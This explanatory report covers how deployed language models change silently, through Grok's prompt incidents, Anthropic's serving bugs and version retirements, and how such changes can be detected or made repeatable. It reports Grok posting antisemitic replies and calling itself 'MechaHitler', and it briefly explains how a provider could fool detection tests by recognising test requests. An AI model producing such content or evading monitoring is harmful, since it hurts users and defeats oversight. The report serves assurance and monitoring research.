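Elon Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X. In 2025, xAI had to explain three episodes in which Grok ran with instructions the company said it had not intended.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, calls the episode brief but gives no times. Babuschkin said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should", but he announced no new controls. Users found the line because the public could read the prompt, but by then it was already in use.

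The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as one about business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement, which blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the behaviour lasted several hours. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone, whom it did not name, had got round it. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

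The unauthorised change may also have affected Grok's answers on topics other than South Africa. When a user later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide*, the company attributed this answer to that change.

According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a change to code that fed into Grok brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the replies. Staff then removed and varied parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend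 "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to reflect the hatred in hateful threads. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Its main promise in May had been to stop employees from bypassing review, which was little protection against an approved software update that changed the prompt as a side effect. The monitoring team it had promised did not prevent a 16-hour incident either. Comparing the approved prompt with the full text reaching Grok, as the Shuttle's contractors did with the orbiter's tapes, would probably have revealed the old lines.

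The July incident then affected xAI's newer model, Grok 4, through another part of the served configuration, its web search tool. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the search found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", which Grok 4 then gave as its name. The answer came from a change in the web pages, and nobody had changed the weights, the prompt or the search tool to produce it. xAI responded by editing the prompt again.

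All of these explanations come from xAI, and for the first two there is little technical detail to check them against.

### How far a prompt resembles an I-load

A system prompt adapts frozen weights to one product, much as a Shuttle I-load adapted a frozen program to one flight. In both cases the frozen part usually gets the most thorough testing, and people can change the settings around it much faster.

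Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a small change to its coding assistant, Claude Code, that got past testing. The company added a line to the assistant's prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, was too wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of tests found no regressions, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. After users complained about Claude Code, staff ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed that the new line lowered scores by 3%. A single bad result among many tests might be chance, but this one appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

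A prompt is harder to check before use than an I-load. An I-load had a type, a unit, an owner and a permitted range. If the limit for stopping the steering jets should be near 0.05 g, a computer can reject 1.61. It cannot apply a range check to an instruction such as "keep it engaging", which has no unit or limits. The instruction's effect depends on the model, the user's message and the rest of the prompt. Anthropic found that its word limit had made coding worse "in combination with other prompt changes", so even testing each line separately could have missed the problem.

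A change to a prompt is therefore closer to a change in the Shuttle's code, and Level 6 testers would have treated the changed code as untested. Changing a system prompt is riskier still, because the prompt comes before every request and may affect any answer.

Numerical settings are much more like I-loads. Temperature is a number with a permitted range, and Claude Code lets users choose among named levels of effort, which control how long the model reasons before answering. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning had made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter delays for most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, yet most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The company reversed the change on 7 April.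 Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, and a range check would not have caught this mistake because medium was a permitted value.

One advantage of prompts over the Shuttle's data is that almost anyone can read them. The users who found the February line in Grok's prompt needed no special training, while the engineer who signed off the Titan's filter constant missed a misplaced decimal point. But reading works best for catching instructions that are plainly wrong, and the July passages looked like ordinary advice on style.

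Anthropic has since promised to control prompts more like the Shuttle's mission data. It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and make changes easier to review and audit. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model, much as some I-loads belonged to a particular orbiter. Anthropic will also give changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial period, then release them gradually.

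### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

People choose prompts and effort levels, but a model's behaviour can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes bugs in the layers below those settings that worsened Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to handle much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The router also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this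 period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on the Google machine-learning chips (TPUs) it used. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

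The remaining bug arose because Claude's software calculated the probabilities of the next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates the software into instructions for the chip, sometimes switched to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Two steps could then get different results for which token was the most probable. In a simplified example, one step rounds the highest probability from 0.407 to 0.41, and the next step drops that token because it uses the unrounded numbers and keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.41.

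Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to correct the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Under certain conditions, this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. On the Shuttle, too, a change in the order of tasks had exposed an old, previously harmless mistake.

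Anthropic discovered the extent of the problems in stages. It first attributed poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software rollout, in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). On 9 September, it announced on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two more problems. Three days later, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

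### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally ran standard tests and released changes to a small group first. The tests did not show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

Such noise can hide a small fault. If the routing error ruined half of the answers it affected, and it affected 0.8% of requests, the average score would fall by roughly 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions with an average score of 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. If the error affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by roughly eight points, which should be easy to see, but only if the test ran on the same servers that customers were using at the time.

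User reports were confusing because the bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's server change, because the change had seemed routine.

The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program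 at a time. The criticism is partly fair for the compiler bug, because a wrong list of probable tokens is easier to spot directly than through a slightly lower score on a general test. However, a unit test would still have needed to reproduce the conditions that triggered the bug.

Another fault affected a small share of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers that November. It lasted about 20 hours, according to IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), much less time than the August faults. But one smaller incident is weak evidence that the new controls were working.

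### Similar faults in coding assistants

OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding assistant, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in the software that restricts the model's choice of tokens made answers change language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more.

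The investigators compared the exact tokens that had reached the model over several months. They found that OpenAI's software had started adding two blank-line characters around the tool descriptions. The extra characters made no difference to performance, but they would not have appeared in a customer's own record of its prompt. OpenAI also removed more than 60 switches for turning features on and off, and moved all its employees to the setup its customers used.

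On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Staff had trouble reproducing the fault because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which ran only inside the company. The Titan's checkers had likewise tested its software with default constants instead of the configuration in use. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

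None of the three Claude Code changes that spring affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. In early April, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code might have no longer had access to its reasons for its last edit, but a developer testing the same model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

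## Can users tell when the model behind an interface has changed?

A company that builds on another firm's model requests it by name, and may know nothing else about what is running. Some names always refer to the same version of a model, while others are switched to a newer version whenever the provider decides.

| Name | What it points to |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | One dated version of GPT-4o |
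| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed version |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| gpt-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in its family |
| chat-latest | The model that ChatGPT's paying users currently get |

The two Claude names look alike but work differently. Anthropic says the shorter names of its older models move from one version to another, while from the 4.6 generation onwards a name without a date is pinned to one version, whose weights and configuration it promises not to update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for its most capable model, describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent, yet the only name it lists is the undated gpt-6-astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* also lists no dated name.

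OpenAI introduced chat-latest in May 2026 and, according to its *Changelog*, had put a new version behind the name three times by early October. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It announced the fix, kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. Image test results from before the fix no longer described the product. Anthropic's promise covers configuration as well as weights, but such a promise cannot rule out accidents like the company's serving faults in 2025.

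A pinned version also has an end date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. It may give only two weeks for preview models, and it can shorten any of these periods over safety or legal concerns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. The notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in October 2026 was only three months, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list of retirements. When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it.

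Even six months is less than the eight months the Shuttle's contractor spent verifying a release. The owner of a medical or industrial product would have to test the replacement and rebuild the assurance argument in those six months. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect behaviour to change between versions and recommends that they pin a version and run their own tests.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

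In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so the scores mostly measured which answer each version usually gave. The June version also put formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the code from running as it stood, but the study did not test whether the code itself was correct. The study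 presented a clear change in behaviour as a loss of ability.

The criticism is right about ability, but the formatting marks alone would have broken a product that ran GPT-4's code automatically.

The study did not catch a silent update either, because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, OpenAI had offered the two versions as separate models. Catching one requires repeatedly testing the model offered under the same name, which is expensive with ordinary benchmarks. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day, at a cost of $5 a day, and was abandoned after 40 days.

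### Testing whether two distributions are equal

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers compare distributions, meaning how often each possible answer comes up. The model counts as unchanged only if the distribution of answers to every prompt is the same as it was before. Nobody can try every prompt, so a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

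Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost with a test called log-probability tracking, which uses the log-probabilities that some providers return with each answer. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so 50% becomes −0.69. One reply can contain these values for up to 20 likely tokens, which gives far more information than the chosen token alone.

1. Send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. Do this 10 times.
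2. Repeat step 1 at a later date.
3. For each token, average its log-probability over the earlier replies and over the later ones, and find the distance between the two averages. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Average these distances over all the tokens. Call the result S.
5. Shuffle the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of 10, and calculate S again. Do this many times.

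Suppose there are only two tokens. The first averaged −0.50 earlier and −0.56 later, and the second averaged −1.20 and −1.08. The distances are 0.06 and 0.12, so S, their average, is 0.09. If the model has not changed, the order of the replies should not matter, and random splits should often give an S at least this large. If only 20 of 10,000 splits do, an unchanged model would produce such an S about 0.2% of the time. Statisticians call this a permutation test.

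Sending a model the letter "x" can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose, such as better medical answers, because fine-tuning usually alters all of the model's weights and its reply to "x" depends on those weights.

To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered copies of five small models by fine-tuning on as little as one example, deleting a small fraction of the weights, or adding random noise. Log-probability tracking achieved an AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the probability that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher S than a comparison of the original with itself, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions achieved 0.878. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the main advantage of log-probability tracking is its price. It costs $0.14 a year for each endpoint (one model as served by one provider), compared with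 $332 for the algebra questions.

The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Sending a full set of 20 requests every hour would cost about $2.84 a year, but a user can avoid that expense by comparing one day's hourly replies with the next day's.

Changes made with LoRA adapters were the hardest to detect. In the smallest model, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning.

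### Four months of hourly monitoring

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised about 227 false alarms a day, so they reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, and these models accounted for all but three of the suspected changes, even though their original files are public and never change. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

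An S of 1 is a large shift, equivalent to each token's probability changing by a factor of about 2.7. The monitoring would presumably have missed a change as small as the single training steps that the method detected in the laboratory. The result for OpenAI is consistent with the company keeping pinned versions fixed, but it does not rule out smaller changes.

No provider confirmed a change either. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different pieces of text.

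### Prompts on the border between two answers

Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. A later method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the visible answer. It uses border inputs, prompts where two or more next tokens are nearly tied as the most likely.

At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the token with the highest score. If one token scores far above the rest, a small change to the weights won't change the answer. If two tokens are tied, tiny variations in the servers' arithmetic decide between them, so the same prompt sometimes gets one answer and sometimes the other. Even a very small change to the weights can then put one token consistently ahead, so that the other answer stops appearing.

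The mathematics is simple for two tokens. If the first token's score is ahead by a gap g, then at temperature T the model picks it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose a change to the model alters the gap by a small amount δ. The strength of the evidence from one answer, measured as a squared signal-to-noise ratio, is about

p(1 − p) × δ² / T²

At a temperature of 1, a tied prompt gives 0.25δ² of evidence and a prompt with a gap of 1 gives 0.20δ², so the choice between them makes little difference. At a temperature of 0.1, the tied prompt gives 25δ² and the other gives only 0.0045δ². As the temperature approaches zero, the evidence from a tied prompt grows without limit for almost any change to the weights, while the evidence from any other prompt falls to zero.

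Computers store scores with limited precision, and rounding creates many exact ties, which should otherwise be extremely rare. The researchers find border inputs by trying very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then check whether the model has changed by getting three new answers to each.

On altered copies of nine small models, this method achieved an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only visible answers cost $67 a year and achieved an AUC of 0.88.

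The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. Allowing some models to reason before answering raised the share to 78%. They had chosen cheap endpoints, so these figures may not apply to the most expensive models.

The researchers actually monitored fewer endpoints: they checked 53, from an earlier list, once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a public notice. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3, a different model with twice as many weights. A customer who had specified version 0.3 and missed the notice would have been using the new model under the old name.

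### Resellers that may serve another model

Some companies resell access to many providers' models through one interface. A dishonest reseller can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that relies on models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number or a colour, each model has its own set of answers that it gives most often.

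An auditor first asks the official provider five such questions, 1,000 times each, and counts the answers. The auditor then asks the reseller each question 50 times and tests whether the proportions match. Two models may happen to give the same common answers to some questions, so when the test combines the five results, it gives most weight to the questions that show the clearest difference.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. They also simulated resellers that swapped the model for only some requests. With enough answers, they could estimate the share of swapped requests quite accurately.

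The researchers set up these substitutions themselves, so the results do not show how common the fraud is. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a separate survey they cite, found deceptive claims among unofficial resellers.

An honest reseller can also fail the test, so a customer who alleges fraud on that evidence alone may be wrong. When Miao and colleagues kept the right model but made modest changes to its instructions, such as asking for answers in a particular format, DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed at most 31% of the time after minor changes.

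For open-weight models, an auditor can run a private copy and compare the provider's answers with it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent a provider 100 ordinary user questions once each and asked their own copy each question 100 times. They scored every answer by how predictable its words were to their copy, then ranked the provider's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same question. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

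They found that a small Llama model behaved differently at both providers they checked. They could not reliably detect when two other models were stored with 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. An older test they ran for comparison strongly flagged a Mistral model at a third provider, but the cause was a missing space at the start of each answer.

### What an alarm leaves open

These tests can detect that a model has changed, but they don't measure safety. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on insecure code and its later repair of the model both changed the weights, so either could have set off an alarm. You can't tell from the size of S whether a change is dangerous. After an alarm, the owner of an application still has to rerun its safety tests to find out whether the assurance argument holds.

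The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the model has stayed the same. While Anthropic's routing error was affecting 0.8% of requests, a user sending one request an hour would have had only about an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once in a day, and a single bad reply would have been hard to detect among the other 23. Tests of the first token can also miss a change that appears only later in an answer, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times.

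A provider that wants to hide a change could recognise the test requests, since few real customers send the letter "x" every hour, and answer them with the old model or a stored reply. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary questions, which are harder to recognise, but their method requires a copy of the model's weights, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic do not have for the main commercial models.

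Providers can also withdraw features that the cheapest tests need. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities and does not let customers set the temperature, so customers cannot track log-probabilities, and border inputs lose most of their sensitivity. A customer could still adapt the reseller test by comparing the favourite numbers and colours Astra gives now with those it gave last month. But OpenAI does not let customers switch off Astra's reasoning, so they would probably pay for some reasoning with each of the 250 answers.

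## Why can an unchanged model give different answers to the same input?

Chauvin and colleagues distinguish intentional from unintentional variation in an unchanged model's answers. The intentional variation comes from choosing tokens partly at random, and turning off the random choice removes it. The unintentional variation remains because it comes mainly from how servers do arithmetic.

### Choosing tokens at random

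At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, z. The server turns these scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose the only candidates are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. At a temperature of 0.2, dividing the scores by the temperature makes the exponents 10 and 5, and the probability of "yes" rises to 99.3%. Someone who asked 100 times would get "no" about 27 times at the higher temperature and probably once or not at all at the lower one. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so servers take the token with the highest score.

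Random choices can be repeated exactly, because computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. With a fixed seed, or a temperature of zero, the same scores should always lead to the same text. But the scores can differ slightly from one request to the next.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

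(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, adding each 4 gives 1,004, which rounds back down to 1,000, so both fours are lost. In the second, the fours are added together first, and 1,008 rounds up. Real computers keep more digits, but they also round, so the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

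An unchanged model can give different answers to the same input because servers save time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch, and the set of requests in the batch keeps changing. A server given exactly the same set would repeat itself. A common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause. It multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit.

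Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, show how the size of the batch changes the order of addition. Imagine a chip with two processing units that has to add four numbers for each request. If there is only one request, the units share it, each adding two of the numbers. If there are four requests, there is enough work for each unit to take whole requests and add the numbers from left to right. With three-digit arithmetic and the numbers 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, the same request gets two different totals:

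Alone: (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In a batch of four: ((1,000 + 4) + 4) + 4 → 1,000

The amount of other work the server has at that moment can change the order of the calculations, and so the answer. A customer can neither see nor control this load, but other customers' text does not get into the answer. Splitting a long prompt into pieces, or reusing stored work from an earlier request, can also change the order.

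### From a rounding error to a different answer

These differences seldom change an answer unless the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, as in the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 20% and 80% and negligible for those near 0% or 100%.

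Once one token changes, everything after it may change, because the model continues from its own earlier text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again alongside other traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no tokens matched immediately after it. They seem to have compared the answers position by position, so a single extra word would have made the text after it count as different even if the meaning stayed the same.

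Storing numbers with more digits makes an unchanged model less likely to give different answers to the same input. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of a reasoning model on mathematics problems at a temperature of zero, with different hardware and batch sizes. With a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point. With 32-bit numbers, which take up twice the memory, 2.2% did.

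### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct. The responses diverged further after that, which produced the rest of the 80 versions.

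The company then made the calculations batch-invariant, which means that the numbers for a request are always added in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For example, a server combining 1,000 stored items from a conversation might normally divide them into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the chip busy. The company fixed the size of each part instead, so with parts of 256, there are always three full parts and one of 232. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

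Using the same order of addition for every batch size made the model slower, because an order that suits a large batch can be slow for a small one. On a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after some improvement.

### What customers of commercial models get

Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, making 14 deployments, in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. The models had to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met specific items in US guidance, and quote their evidence. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times a day for two days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts got differing results within the first day, for six of the deployments and for a model on Suzuki's own batch-invariant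 server.

| Model and route | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

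Much of this variation may have been deliberate. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, the setting that turns off random choice, and the four from Google accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero, and its verdict still changed on four prompts through Anthropic's own interface. Customers of the other models cannot turn off random choice, so they cannot tell how much of the variation is unintended.

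On the private server, Suzuki could isolate the effect of batching. When eight programs sent requests at once with batch invariance on, all 350 outputs were identical to those from requests sent one at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on five. Batch invariance made the run take 18% longer.

### The price of repeatability in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving open-weight models, now have repeatable modes based on batch invariance. These can cost far more than Suzuki's 18%. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, depending on the program, model and traffic. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the cost.

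Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recheck it in blocks of a fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token does not match, the server resumes generating from that point. It checks only the requests that need repeatable output. In one test, 11 requests ran together and one of them had to be repeatable. SGLang's own repeatable-output mode cut the total speed from 931 tokens a second to 415, while the new method cut it only to 911.

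Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. This method handled 15% to 324% more work than vLLM's repeatable mode, but it wastes computation when few real requests are waiting. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that a similar design took more than three times as long as ordinary batching.

Xin and colleagues reported the smallest slowdown in November 2026. Their method keeps the fast routines but stops batch size from influencing which one the server chooses. On two open-weight models, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal figure. To get this speed, engineers have to tune the system for the traffic they expect. When the settings were tuned for the wrong traffic, tokens took up to four times as long.

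Besides assurance, another reason for this work is reinforcement learning, where small numerical differences between the program that generates answers and the program that learns from them can ruin the training. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary serving, while training with their method stayed stable.

A mode that a developer calls deterministic may not give repeatable results in every situation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four set-ups of vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes by varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and its use of stored results. Three of the four passed every comparison with a Llama model, but all four had mismatches of every type with a Gemma model. Qin and colleagues then built a server with a computer-checked proof that such variations cannot change the model's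 scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, so it does not rule out a fault like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025.

None of these guarantees holds when the hardware changes. When Suzuki moved the repeatable system to a different type of graphics processor, the verdict changed on 30 of the 650 items whose prompts had stayed the same. Two machines with the new type of processor gave identical results. The baseline should therefore include the type of processor as well as the weights.

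### Computers that had to agree

The Shuttle's four primary computers also ran identical software, and according to Carlow, the operating system made sure that they all received identical data from the orbiter's equipment. There was no legitimate reason for their results to differ, so NASA treated a computer that fell out of sync with the others as faulty. The crew could therefore spot a failed computer without working out which calculation was right.

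PASS was not perfectly repeatable from one run to the next, however. In earlier flight software, every task started at a fixed point in a repeating cycle. Carlow explains that this made the software's behaviour repeatable but left little room for change. The Shuttle's designers expected many changes, so they had the computers run tasks by priority instead. This scheduling may be one reason some timing errors, such as the one that stopped the first launch attempt, appeared only occasionally. NASA needed the four computers to agree with one another during critical phases of a flight more than it needed two flights to run identically. At quieter times, Ogletree notes, single computers could run different programs.

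Four copies of a language model on ordinary servers could disagree when nothing was wrong, so a disagreement would be weak evidence of a fault. In 2025, one of Anthropic's serving bugs made the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. If the copies ran on identical hardware with batch-invariant software and the same seed, a mismatch would suggest a fault, such as a wrong setting or a misrouted request. As on the Shuttle, the comparison would not catch a mistake that all the copies shared.

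### Does assurance need repeatability?

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. An engineer can rerun the request that led to an accident, see the same failure, and change one thing at a time to find the cause. If the failure appears at random in one run out of 200, the engineer needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeatability also makes regression tests easier to interpret, because any difference in the output must come from the change under test. Recording every answer is a partial substitute, because a record preserves what the system produced but, as Suzuki points out, does not show that the system would still produce it.

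A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the example of a server that is deterministic because it always returns the same meaningless token. The Titan's mistyped filter constant was also wrong in the same way every time the software used it.

A guarantee of repeatability also covers only identical inputs. Customers seldom send a test prompt word for word, and changing one word may change the answer. The owner of a repeatable model still has to estimate how often it fails across all the inputs it may receive, so the claim in the assurance argument is still about a failure rate.

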